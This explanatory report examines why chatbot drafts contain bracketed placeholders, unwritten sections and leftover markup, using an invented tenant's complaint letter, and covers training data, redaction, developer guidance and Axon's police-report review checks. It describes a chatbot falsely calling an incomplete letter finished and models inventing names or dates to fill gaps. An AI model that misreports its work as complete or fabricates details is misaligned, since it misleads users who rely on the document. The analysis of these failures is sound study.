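# Placeholders and unfinished text in documents written by chatbots: causes, detection and evaluation

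## What counts as a placeholder or an unfinished document?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft letters, reports, articles and forms. The drafts are usually neatly formatted, but some have gaps, such as a bracket where a name should be, a heading with nothing useful under it, or a last sentence that breaks off. Some of these gaps are mistakes, others are a sensible response to a request that left something out, and a few only look like gaps. A made-up letter can introduce most of the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

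Joan Pritchard rents an apartment, and her boiler broke down three weeks ago. On November 24 she asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint to her landlord. She gives her name and address, the date the boiler failed (November 3), the date of an email she sent about it (November 10) and her rent, $900 a month. She wants the letter to ask for a third of the rent back for the 21 days without heat, and to show the arithmetic. She also mentions that she phoned before she emailed, but not when, and she never gives the landlord's name. The chatbot replies that here is her complete letter, ready to send, and then produces this:

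> November 24
>
> Dear [Landlord's Name],
>
> I am writing about the boiler in my apartment, 12 Harrow Street, No. 4. It broke down on November 3, and I have had no heat or hot water since.
>
> I first reported the problem by phone on [date of call] and wrote to you about it on November 10. Nobody has come to fix it.
>
> **Rent reduction**
>
> This section will explain the rent reduction I am requesting and how I calculated it.
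>
> Sincerely,
> Joan Pritchard

The two brackets are *placeholders*, marked blanks that stand where specific content should go. Brackets are the usual mark, but "TBD" and half-written dates like 2025-XX-XX also count. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide for the encyclopedia's volunteer editors, calls such text "fill-in-the-blank" and notes that some users forget to fill in the blanks. The mark matters because it shows Joan where content is missing and roughly what belongs there.

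The paragraph about rent is an *unwritten section*, a part of the document that the user asked for but did not get, or got only as an outline or a promise. It is harder to spot than a bracket because it is a grammatical sentence under a proper heading. The Wikipedia guide gives a real example from the article on metaphysics, a passage that begins "In this section, we will discuss" and never discusses the subject. An unwritten section like Joan's is also harder to excuse. The chatbot had no way of knowing the landlord's name, but Joan had supplied everything it needed to calculate the rent: $900 over a 30-day month is $30 a day, 21 days come to $630, and a third of that is $210.

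The cheerful opening line is a *completion claim*, a statement by the assistant that the work is finished, whether or not it is. This one is false, and if Joan believes it, she will mail a letter to "[Landlord's Name]".

The chatbot could have avoided both brackets by writing "Dear Mr. Henderson" and "by phone on November 5". Those would be *invented details*, which are names, dates, figures or sources that a model makes up to fill a gap instead of marking it. They would make the letter worse, even though it would look better. A reader could identify them only by comparing the letter with Joan's request or with the facts, because a correct letter would also say "Dear Mr. Henderson" if that were the landlord's name and Joan had given it.

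*Leftover markup* consists of a chatbot product's internal codes that remain when someone copies its text elsewhere. If the chatbot had searched the web for tenants' rights and cited what it found, Joan's pasted letter might contain the string turn0search0 after a sentence about housing law. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* dates these codes in ChatGPT's output to February 2025 and explains that they appear where the chatbot tries to add an external link. Someone can fix the text by deleting the code or restoring the link, without having to supply a missing fact.

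### How an answer gets written, and how it ends

The remaining two terms, early stop and cut-off output, concern the way a text came to its end, so they need a little machinery.

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the answer so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The line telling Joan that her letter was complete was therefore a prediction, because the model wrote it before any of the letter. Many current models write some hidden reasoning before they answer, and they may draft and check there, but they still write the visible answer in order.

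An answer ends when the software picks a special token, the *end token*, which has some probability at every step, like any other token. No separate check compares the text with the request before the writing stops. The request does influence the probabilities, so a model can learn to continue until it has covered everything, but this can fail.

A clean ending doesn't prove that a document is finished. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a paper on making chatbots less wordy, describes a method that raises the pressure to stop as an answer grows longer. To avoid cutting answers off midway, the method adds a gate that blocks this extra pressure from ending the text at a point the gate recognizes as incomplete. According to the paper, the gate deals with structure and not meaning, so an answer can end at a valid boundary "while omitting information requested by the user". Joan's letter, which has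 a greeting, full sentences and a signature, also ends at a valid boundary.

(Not every model works token by token. Diffusion language models start from a stretch of masked positions and fill them in, and *Rainbow Padding* (2025) notes that they need a length fixed in advance. The ones it examines use the end token both to close an answer and to pad the unused space, and they can write less when they have more room. The chatbots in this report are of the ordinary kind unless the text says otherwise.)

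The other way an answer can end is by reaching the *output limit*, a cap on the number of tokens in one response. The text then stops, quite possibly in the middle of a word. If Joan's letter ended with "a third of the rent for 21 days, which comes to", that would probably be *cut-off output*, meaning text that ends because it hit a limit on length. In an *early stop*, the model itself ends the answer before giving the user the content or length they wanted. People often say that the model "chose" to stop, which need only mean that it produced the end token.

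A developer can usually look up which of the two happened. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response from its Claude models through the programming interface carries a label for why it stopped. The label end_turn means that Claude finished by itself, and max_tokens means that the response reached the limit the developer set. A third label covers responses that filled the context window, the total amount of text the model can handle at once. Other labels cover cases such as refusals and calls to outside tools. The person who receives Joan's letter has no such label and has to guess from the last line.

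Even when the label is available, end_turn is weak evidence that an answer is finished, because it shows only that the model ended it. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to "Use the response", which is reasonable for a program that has to do something next, but Joan's letter would also be labeled end_turn despite its missing section. The same documentation describes responses of two or three tokens that have no content and are still labeled end_turn, typically after the model has received the result of a tool call.

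"Early stop" and "cut-off output" name causes, while "unwritten section" names a result that either can produce. A section can also be left unwritten when neither occurs, as in Joan's letter, where the model left a gap and continued to the end of the letter.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on example requests paired with example answers, a stage called *instruction tuning*. *VoidPadding* (2026) reports that each pair ends with an end token, so the model learns both what an answer looks like and where it ends. If the example letters tend to be short, or to open with a bracketed name, the model learns that too.

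The next stage is *preference training*. People or an automated judge compare or score several answers to the same request, and further training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The score typically covers the whole answer, so a letter with an unfilled placeholder can still win if the grader preferred it to a letter with invented details about the landlord, or didn't notice the placeholder.

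### Hard cases

Square brackets are also used in finished writing. An editor who quotes a letter with a misspelling puts "[sic]" after the error to show that it was in the original. A decent test for a placeholder is whether somebody is supposed to replace the bracketed text before the document goes out. By this test, "[Landlord's Name]" is a placeholder, but "[sic]" and "[emphasis added]" are not.

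A numbered citation in square brackets also passes that test, but it can still expose a gap. The number points to an entry in a list of references. If the chatbot wrote the numbers but left out the list, the list is an unwritten section, and the citations only reveal that it is missing. If the list exists but the chatbot made up the entry, the entry is an invented detail. Leftover markup such as turn0search0 is similar to a numbered citation because it was also a pointer. It worked in the chat window but lost its target when the text was copied.

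Sample code in Anthropic's documentation adds a bracketed notice to the end of any truncated answer so that the reader knows the text is incomplete. A document with this notice is unfinished, but the notice is not a placeholder, because nobody is meant to fill it in.

An outline is complete if the user asked for one, but unfinished if the user asked for the report itself. With long reports, assistants often offer an outline first and ask for approval before writing the rest. That seems fine as long as the assistant calls it an outline. If the assistant calls it the report, it falsely claims to have finished when nearly all of the report is missing.

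When a user asks for a template, the placeholders in it still meet the definition, but they aren't faults. Suppose Joan runs a tenants' association and asks a chatbot for a letter that any member can adapt. She wants "[Landlord's Name]" left in brackets, and it would be a mistake to sign the letter "Joan Pritchard". In other cases, the user supplies the template and the chatbot has to fill it in. *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023), an early guide to writing instructions for chatbots, recommends that users give the model a template with placeholders in capitals or brackets and tell it to fit its output into them. A placeholder left unfilled is then a failure, because the task was to fill it.

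The signature line is the hardest of these cases to classify. A ruled blank above Joan's printed name meets the definition of a placeholder, because it marks a place where specific content should go. But Joan has to sign by hand, so a paper letter with only that line blank is as finished as the chatbot can make it. If she sends her complaint by email, the line is unnecessary.

In all these cases, whether a gap is a fault depends on what the user asked for and what the model was told, including in instructions the user may never see, and not on how the gap looks. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a paper on automatically improving prompts, prints one such set of instructions, for removing private details from a request. The model must replace names with labels such as RECIPIENT_NAME and follow the rule "When in doubt, replace with a placeholder." Under that rule, the landlord's real name would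 be the error, even if Joan had typed it herself.

A company's published rules can set a default for requests that leave the point open. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company intends its models to behave, prefers something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email message, to a partial version that needs more work. Joan's letter falls short of that. Yet the same document approves of an incomplete answer in another example. A user wants every variable renamed in a file of computer code, and the file is longer than the 1,024 tokens the model may write. The approved reply explains the limit, delivers the first part and offers to continue. OpenAI counts it as a violation to run out of tokens mid-message, and also to shorten the file and leave the user to fill in the rest. The model can only get this right if it knows about the limit, which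 is why OpenAI undertakes to inform it whenever a developer sets one. (These examples come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce a newer version, of August 18, 2026, with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

All of this makes a document hard to judge by itself. Someone who has only Joan's letter can see both brackets and, with a little attention, the missing arithmetic, but can't tell whether she told the chatbot her landlord's name.

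## Why does a chatbot write a bracket where a fact should be?

The most common reason for a bracket is probably that the chatbot was never given the fact, as when Joan didn't tell it who her landlord was. This is uncertain because nobody seems to have published a count of how often chatbots leave bracketed placeholders in their drafts, or a breakdown by cause.

A missing fact explains why the landlord's name isn't in the letter, but not why the model wrote "[Landlord's Name]" instead of making up a name, leaving a space or asking Joan. That choice depends on how the model picks its next token and on the text it learned from.

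### The token after "Sincerely,"

Suppose a model has been trained on a large amount of general text but not yet as an assistant. It is drafting a letter and has just written "Sincerely," and a line break. The table gives invented probabilities for the next token when the prompt doesn't name the sender and when it includes the sentence "My name is Joan Pritchard."

| Next token | No name in the prompt | Name in the prompt |
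|---|---|---|
| [ | 30% | 1% |
| Joan | 1% | 96% |
| All other first names together | 54% | 1% |
| Anything else, including the end token | 15% | 2% |

When the prompt contains the writer's name, the model is much more likely to sign a letter with it than with a bracket. Letters usually end with the writer's name, and the model can copy it from the prompt.

Without the name, the model still gives first names a total probability of 55%, but this is split among thousands of names, and let's say none of them gets more than 2%. The opening bracket is a single token with a probability of 30%. Software that always picks the most likely token will therefore print the bracket every time, even though names have a higher total probability. Software that draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities will print the bracket in 30% of letters and a made-up name in 55%.

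Once a model has written an opening bracket, it usually completes the placeholder. If "Your" comes after the bracket with a probability of 90%, then "Name" with 95% and the closing bracket with 98%, the model completes "[Your Name]" 84% of the time.

Instruction tuning and preference training then change these probabilities. A bracket becomes more likely if graders dislike made-up names and less likely if they dislike unfinished drafts. Models from different companies are therefore likely to treat a missing fact differently, and in at least one experiment they did.

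Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, gave three models standard test questions in which details such as names, places and dates had been replaced with tags like <NAME>. In the example they print, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o said that information was missing and gave no answer. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, assigned its own values to the tags and reasoned from them to the correct answer. On a set of puzzles about keeping track of seven shuffled objects, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.6% to zero and Claude's from 100% to 4.8%, while Mistral's fell only from 22.8% to 12.8%. All three models are old, and they were answering test questions, not drafting letters, so the percentages don't carry over to Joan's case, though the difference between models that report missing information and models that fill it in probably does.

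### Facts that get lost on the way

Sometimes the user does supply the fact and the model never receives it. Many people reach a language model through an application, which wraps their words in a prompt of its own. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, extracted 2,163 distinct prompt templates from open-source applications, including some from Uber and Microsoft. A prompt template is fixed text with variables in it, such as {user_requirement}, which the application replaces with real input before it calls the model. (Programmers call these variables placeholders too. They belong in the instructions, though, and the user should never see them.)

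Suppose a property company's template contains the line "Sign every letter as {{agent_name}}", and a bug leaves the variable empty. Depending on the software, the model receives either the raw braces or a sentence that breaks off after "as". It might copy the braces into the letter, change them to "[Agent Name]", or make up an agent. The developer can easily confirm this cause in a single case by reading the prompt that the application sent, but it is unclear how often it happens. Mao and colleagues filled the variables with sample data before testing how templates affect a model's answers. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means their tests didn't cover variables left empty.

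A chatbot may also write a bracket because it copied one from an example in its prompt. Developers often include a few sample answers, and if a sample letter is signed "[Your Name]", the model might sign its own letter the same way. There is some evidence of such copying in very small models. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) describes using a model with 1.7 billion parameters to replace private details with realistic fakes. Every prompt contained the same three worked examples, and the model repeated the example outputs word for word, whatever the input was. A less compressed version of the model made byte-for-byte the same mistakes, which suggests that heavy compression wasn't the cause. The large models behind commercial chatbots are much better at telling an example from the task, so this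 is at best a hint about how they behave.

Privacy software removes facts on purpose. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of methods for doing this, describes the usual arrangement, in which a program called a redactor sits between the application and the model. The redactor looks for the customer's own details, which the company already knows, patterns such as phone numbers, and in some designs other people's names. It replaces each with a numbered tag, so the model receives [PERSON_1] and [PHONE_NUMBER_2]. Afterwards the application can put the real values back if its output needs them.

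If Joan's request passed through such a system and the application skipped the last step, her letter would begin "Dear [PERSON_1]" even though she had typed the landlord's name. The model would have worked correctly, because it copied the tag it received in place of the name, just as it would have copied "Henderson".

A language model can also do the redacting. *Simplicity is Enough* includes privacy instructions that tell the model to use a placeholder when in doubt and to apply a list of approved labels consistently, including <SENDER_NAME>, <DATE> and <DEADLINE>. One of the tasks the instructions mention is a "firm but polite follow-up email". After rewriting, a request for that email could easily reach the next model with no real names or dates.

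The form of a bracket can suggest where it came from. People write "[Your Name]" in templates, double braces suggest an unfilled variable, and a numbered tag like [PERSON_1] suggests privacy software. The form is not conclusive, because a model can rewrite one form as another and numbered tags also occur in models' training text.

### What the training text contributes

The 30% for the opening bracket in the table most likely comes from templates. Real complaint letters mostly stay private. Those on the public web were largely published for others to adapt, so they end with "[Your Name]". The same goes for contracts and forms. If this is right, blanks are far more common in the letters a model learns from on the web than in the letters people send.

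That argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* justifies marking blanks with capitals or brackets by saying that such formats are common in the text the model learned from, but it doesn't count them. The evidence for computer code is firmer. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model trained on code, reports that annotators were hired to find personal details in a sample of the training files. They marked 22,950 items and had to note whether each was confidential, part of a license notice, or a placeholder. So dummy values were common enough in real code to need their own category. A similar count for letters would be more useful here, along with a test of how models sign letters before any assistant training.

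Training text also contains blanks that no human author put there. Developers often strip personal details from data before they train on it, and the stripping leaves marks:

- *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes replacing the usernames in programmers' discussions with labels such as username_1.
- Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, replaces personal details in support chats with a label for the type of detail.
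- Hospital discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a widely used medical dataset, have long runs of underscores where names and dates used to be.

Models may learn to write placeholders from training data that contains them. The best-known candidate is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between the public and 25 chatbots from 2023. LMSYS, which released it, had people's names replaced, so that a user's "My Name is Mary" became "My Name is NAME_1", and warned that this might affect the quality of the data.

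Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who created the collection, were the first to train models on it. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and another on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for. They tested both on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation. The first copy came close to Vicuna, a popular chatbot of the time, scoring 47.7 against 49.8 on MMLU. Neither benchmark measures whether the models had started to address people as NAME_1, and no published test seems to have checked.

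There are two reasons to doubt that these tags cause much of the trouble. First, a model that had learned its blanks from LMSYS-Chat-1M should sign letters "NAME_1", but the complaints are about "[Your Name]". Second, if the user writes "My Name is NAME_1" and the answer calls the user NAME_1, the model learns to copy the name from the request, which works just as well when the name is a real one. The harmful examples would be conversations in which the model has no tag to copy because the tag appears only in the answer, for instance where the redactor replaced the name of a character in a story.

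A model can learn marks like that from its training data. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, planted harmless coding habits in 4,000 training conversations, as if ten different programmers had written the code. For example, one imaginary programmer separated statements with semicolons, and another added needless parentheses. They fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on these conversations, then had it solve a set of new tasks, five times each. On average, a given habit appeared in at least one of the five solutions for 24% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same chance of showing the habit, it would appear in roughly one solution in twenty.

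They then repeated the training with a filter. A second model flagged the stretches of text it predicted least well, and the model in training still received those stretches as input but was not trained to produce them. The figure fell to 1.3%, but only to 8.5% when they skipped the same amount of text at random. The experiment tested semicolons rather than name placeholders, and a habit that runs through all of one programmer's code is a stronger pattern than an occasional NAME_1. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that models ignore such leftover marks, and it gives developers a way to keep the text in training without teaching models to reproduce the marks.

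Studies of redacted training text have mostly tested tasks other than writing documents. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, write that there has been "little effort in understanding the effects" of training on it. They trained models on medical notes with the redactions left in, and on a version with realistic substitutes, but these models find private details in text and don't generate text. Pal and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on redacted data, and tested whether they still classified texts and answered questions correctly. Some researchers clean the text first. *CURA* (2026), a paper on predicting patients' risks, reports deleting the long runs of underscores from the MIMIC-IV notes before using them.

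Collections of chats may spread brackets more directly, through the chatbots' own replies. Chatbots wrote about half the text in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT signed a letter "[Your Name]" in 2023, a model trained on that conversation learns to do the same, which is exactly what people complain about. WildChat is still in use. *Olmo WildChat*, posted by xiaoqingsun004 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a version of the open model Olmo 3 with further training on 10,000 WildChat conversations.

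Chatbots seem to pick up each other's phrases in this way. The LessWrong post *who do llms self identify as* reports a test of 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" About 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. According to the post, soon after ChatGPT came out, virtually any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. A sign-off could spread between models the same way as a name, but nobody seems to have traced one.

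### Training sets that ask for brackets

Some training data includes explicit instructions to write placeholders. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, and one of these is to include a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, "such as [address]". A developer who wants a better score can train on public sets of similar prompts, which combine an ordinary request with a few formal requirements, such as a minimum length, no capital letters, a postscript or at least three placeholders.

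Some prompts ask for placeholders in odd places. One asks for an explanation of photosynthesis with at least three placeholders, "such as [chlorophyll]". The explanation has no missing details for a user to fill in, so the model can only comply by adding brackets that serve no purpose. Another asks for a heartfelt message, in lowercase and with at least five placeholders, to a friend who is going through a tough time. Some prompts contain blanks themselves, including one that begins "How can I [verb] the [object] at [address]". These read as if a language model had written them after seeing too many examples of the instruction.

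Training on such prompts may teach a general habit, so that a model rewarded for leaving five blanks in a message to a friend also leaves some in Joan's letter. This hypothesis is reasonable but unproven, and there is a good argument against it. The request in these prompts explains the brackets, so the model can learn to write them only when told to. The coding habits in the experiment by Tyagi and colleagues had no such explanation, because the conversations contained no instruction to use semicolons.

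An inexpensive experiment could test whether training on the placeholder prompts causes the brackets. One could train two copies of a small model, one with those prompts and one without, ask both for letters, and count the brackets. Half of the requests should contain every fact the letter needs. Missing information can't explain a bracket in those letters, so any difference between the copies would have to come from the training.

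### Telling the model not to do it

People who want a chatbot to stop writing brackets usually begin by forbidding them. In *AI replying with [Your Name]*, a thread on Google's forum for AI developers, a team building a conversational product on Gemini 1.5 Pro reported that "every once in a while" the model wrote [Your Name] or [Your Store Name] in its messages, even though they had told it not to use placeholders for names. Another developer with the same problem had tried "every possible instructions" against placeholders and bracketed items, without success.

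This anecdote is about a model from 2024, and newer models may follow such a ban much more reliably. Neither developer reported how often brackets appeared before or after the ban, so it may have helped a good deal without solving the problem. The thread still shows a limit of such bans. "[Your Store Name]" suggests that the model was writing for a store whose name it didn't have, and forbidding the bracket doesn't supply the name.

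In the invented table, a ban that worked perfectly would remove the bracket's 30%. If that share were spread over the remaining options in proportion, the chance of a made-up first name would rise from 55% to about 79%. The letter would then look finished even when the name in the signature was made up.

In the Gemini case, the conversation history may also have contributed to the problem. The team sent it to the model with each new message, so any earlier reply containing "[Your Name]" would have become part of the prompt, where it could serve as an example. Nobody in the thread tested this, but a developer could do so by deleting the bracket from the history and trying again.

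One participant in the thread suggested filtering out the placeholders afterwards. Another pointed out that the sentence sometimes no longer makes sense without them. Joan's letter would say that she "first reported the problem by phone on and wrote to you about it on November 10", and it would lose the only sign that a date was missing.

The better suggestion was to "Give it the name." The developer who made it changed his application to send the user's words in a small structured record instead of as plain text, with separate fields for the username, the question and the earlier conversation. He gave no figures, but the approach deals with the cause, and an experiment by Pal and colleagues supports the general idea. They repeated some of their tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet after restoring the kinds of detail that the questions depended on, while still hiding others. On the puzzles with seven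 shuffled objects, the score rose from 4.8% to 93%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it rose from 44.6% to 90.1%, compared with 96.9% when nothing was hidden. Instructions about tags could not have produced these gains, because the answers depended on the missing details.

An application can also check its variables before it calls the model. If agent_name is empty, it can stop and prompt for the name, which is much less trouble than finding the gap after the letter has been sent.

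Some facts will still be missing because the user doesn't know them or hasn't thought of them, so the prompt needs a rule for what the model should do instead of writing a bracket. "Don't use placeholders" could become "If you don't know the sender's name, sign as Customer Support", or "If a date is missing, leave it out of the sentence and list it above the letter." The first rule shifts probability from the bracket to a harmless signature. The second would have suited Joan, whose letter doesn't need the date of the phone call: "I first reported the problem by phone, and wrote to you about it on November 10."

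## When is a placeholder the right answer?

Joan's complaint can do without the date of her phone call, but some letters need the missing fact. Suppose she gives up in January and asks the chatbot for a notice ending her lease. The notice has to say when she will move out, however it is worded.

A model that lacks a fact can ask for it, leave a placeholder, invent a detail, or word the text so that it no longer needs the fact. Each of these is right for some documents.

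### Matching the response to the document

Asking the user for the missing details is best for a cover letter. Someone who types "write me a cover letter for a nursing job" has left out nearly everything an employer would want to read, such as where she trained and which wards she has worked on. If the draft had brackets for all of that, she would still have to write the interesting parts herself. A couple of questions would get the model most of what it needs, provided she is there to answer them. Asking doesn't work if a program sends the request overnight in a batch of two hundred, because nobody is there to reply.

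A placeholder is the right choice for the move-out date in Joan's notice to her landlord. She may not have found another apartment yet, in which case she couldn't give the date if asked. She can still use the rest of the letter. An invented date might commit her to leaving before she has anywhere to go, or give the landlord less notice than her lease requires. She also has to look at the notice again to sign it, and can fill in "[move-out date]" then.

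In a short story about a landlord, the model should invent a name. There is no real landlord for it to be wrong about, and a story about "[Character's Name]" would be of little use. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that the model should provide made-up government statistics when a user wants them for a satirical article, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth".

A short thank-you note is the best case for writing around the gap. Suppose someone wants two lines to thank a neighbor for watering the plants and doesn't mention how long she was away. "Thank you for looking after the plants while I was away" is complete, and answering a question about dates would take her longer than writing the note. OpenAI has a similar rule that a model should omit a detail it is unsure of if the answer doesn't need it. The danger is that nothing in the text shows that a detail is missing.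 Joan's chatbot could have written "an appropriate reduction" in the rent, and her letter would have read smoothly without its main demand.

Whether a placeholder is the right answer depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would catch it. Someone is more likely to catch it if the gap is easy to see and the draft is read before it is used. It also matters whether the user is present, because there is no point in asking for the missing information if nobody is there to answer.

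A placeholder can be better than a guess when users are more likely to notice it than a wrong detail. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot drafts 100 lease notices without being given the dates, and its guesses would be right 60% of the time. Users notice 95% of placeholders but only 20% of wrong dates. Five notices would go out with a placeholder still in them if the chatbot left the dates blank, whereas guessing would produce 40 wrong dates, 32 of which would go out.

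If nobody reads the drafts, the comparison changes. All 100 notices go out with a bracket, against 40 with a wrong date, so placeholders are better only if a wrong date does more than two and a half times as much harm as a missing one. For a lease that seems likely, since a landlord who gets a bracket will probably ask what Joan meant, while one who gets a wrong date may rent out her apartment. (Anyone who scores writing assistants has to choose similar weights for blanks and guesses.)

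### Names that nobody notices

The 20% in that example is a guess, but there are good reasons to think people often miss invented details. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied the names that models supply by default. They gave versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini a set of 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert, and gave many of these versions another 30 asking for a pair, such as two researchers writing a paper together.

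Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named its lone expert Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers. When the prompt asked for a pair, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in seven of 30 answers (23%). Gemini 2.5 Flash was even more predictable, with Aris Thorne as the lone expert 93% of the time and Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova as the pair 37% of the time. The GPT models often used the name Elara Voss but did not regularly pair it with any particular name.

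Brzozowski and Chung argue that the models produce these couples together far more often than chance would. Their figures for Sonnet 4 support this only weakly. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its answers about pairs and Marcus Chen in 30%, so both would appear in 18% of answers even if the model picked each name independently. The evidence is better for Claude Opus 4, where the same calculation gives 10% and the actual rate was 20%, though the difference is only three answers. The couple has mostly disappeared from later versions' answers, with no appearances in Sonnet 4.6's and one in Opus 4.7's.

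All of these prompts asked for fictional people, so inventing a name was the right response. The harm comes when someone presents the names as real. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers that claimed to come from two journals that don't exist. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, less than 5% of the records. Most of the other frequent authors had names that the models had not used unusually often. Still, the researchers had searched by journal title, not by her name.

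A paper by "[Author Name]" would look wrong to anyone who opened it, but a paper by Elena Vasquez looks normal, especially as real people have that name. Brzozowski and Chung had to identify the fakes from other evidence. Neither journal is listed in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and although the papers are dated 2020 to 2023, 99% of the records have registration timestamps from March and April 2026.

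Whoever uploaded those papers meant to deceive people, so a closer parallel to Joan's letter is a customer testimonial box that Brzozowski and Chung found on the marketplace of Framer, a website builder. It comes with sample reviewers, including "Elena Vasquez", a brand strategist. The site's owner should replace her, just as Joan should replace "[Landlord's Name]". But nothing marks the name as a sample, so an owner who forgets will publish praise from a customer who doesn't exist.

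### What developers want, and what models do

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. They should look for the missing fact in the conversation and other trusted sources before they ask. They should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, asking and drafting at the same time if possible. For example, a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, and an offer to switch if they meant a different Rochester. If a developer's program requests translated code and nothing else, replying with a question violates OpenAI's guidance.

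In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a Valentine's Day card, and the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation opens with "My Dearest [Husband's Name]". The placeholder seems to be a smaller problem than the rest of the card, which would suit almost any husband even with the name filled in. The comment on the example complains about a "completely generic card", and the approved reply asks about tone and special memories but not about the husband's name.

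OpenAI is stricter about models admitting gaps in their work. A model that can't carry out an instruction should say so, and deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission. In one example, a user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. In the approved reply, the model calls the poem a first pass and suggests checking the count. Giving the same poem without a warning is a violation. Saying "Ready to send" in Joan's case breaks the spirit of this rule, but it would be a lie only if the model knew about the missing section.

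Anthropic's constitution (by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, also treats honesty as a basic requirement. It lists honesty under being "broadly ethical", separately from being "genuinely helpful". If honesty is a separate requirement, a draft's usefulness doesn't excuse a false claim that it is finished.

Experiments suggest that models ask for missing information less often than they should. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) tested reasoning models on math problems that lacked either a premise or a goal. The models asked for what was missing only about 25% of the time, and about 50% of the time when the prompt told them to ask. When the goal was missing and they didn't ask, they mostly made something up.

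The models may well have detected that something was missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask what the user meant when answering it. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers but not expressions of doubt. It also found that models ask less often when the prompt includes retrieved text, whether or not the question is ambiguous. If Joan's chatbot searched for housing law before drafting the letter, it might be less likely to ask who her landlord is, even though the search results wouldn't tell it.

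When models ask questions, they tend to ask about the right thing. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Claude stacked colored blocks by following instructions that sometimes omitted a color or a number. They asked 168 questions, nearly all about the missing information. When the instructions called for a stack of blue blocks next to four green ones, GPT asked how many blue blocks there should be and suggested four, to match. Suggesting an answer is a good way to ask because the user can just say yes. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* also found the models' questions accurate, so their main weakness seems to be in deciding to ask at all.

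A placeholder wouldn't have been a sensible answer to any of these tasks, so the experiments can't show how models choose between asking a question and leaving a placeholder. Some researchers leave placeholders out of the problem altogether. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), the ideal output draws on both the information the user gives and the unstated information that a complete solution requires. A model that simply starts writing uses only what the user gave. The paper's goal is for the model to also use its best estimate of the unstated information, which it gets by asking or by reasoning.

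For Joan's letter, I includes the landlord's name, which the model can't work out by reasoning. If Joan doesn't answer the question, the formula still requires an estimate, so the model would have to invent a name. A more useful formula would let the model mark part of I as unknown and continue.

### Blanks that force a review

Axon, a police equipment company, deliberately uses placeholders in Draft One, its software for writing police reports. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how the software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report for the officer to edit.

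If the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft contains an instruction in brackets. A sample report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a traffic stop that ended with a warning, and then has the placeholder "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]". The officer presumably had a reason but didn't say it aloud. A language model could easily have made one up, and a court might later have relied on it.

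Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) explains that an officer who tries to submit a report with an [INSERT] statement still in it gets an error message. Before submitting the report, the officer must also type their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail. Police departments can turn on two further checks:

- A minimum amount of editing, from 10% to 40% of the words. Deleting an [INSERT] statement doesn't count toward this, but typing something in its place does.
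- Absurd sentences planted in the draft, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report until they are gone.

The planted sentences test more directly whether anyone has read the draft, but police departments don't seem to want them. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive conceding that most agencies "wouldn't use it".

Critics doubt that the blanks make officers review anything. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, points out that an officer can quickly delete them. The error message only guarantees that the bracket is gone, so a report that omits the reason for the warning would pass unless the department also required a minimum amount of editing. Draft One doesn't keep its first drafts, so it is hard to find out later what an officer filled in or removed. EFF also reports that, at least three times, a bug let officers bypass the safeguards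 against submitting unread reports.

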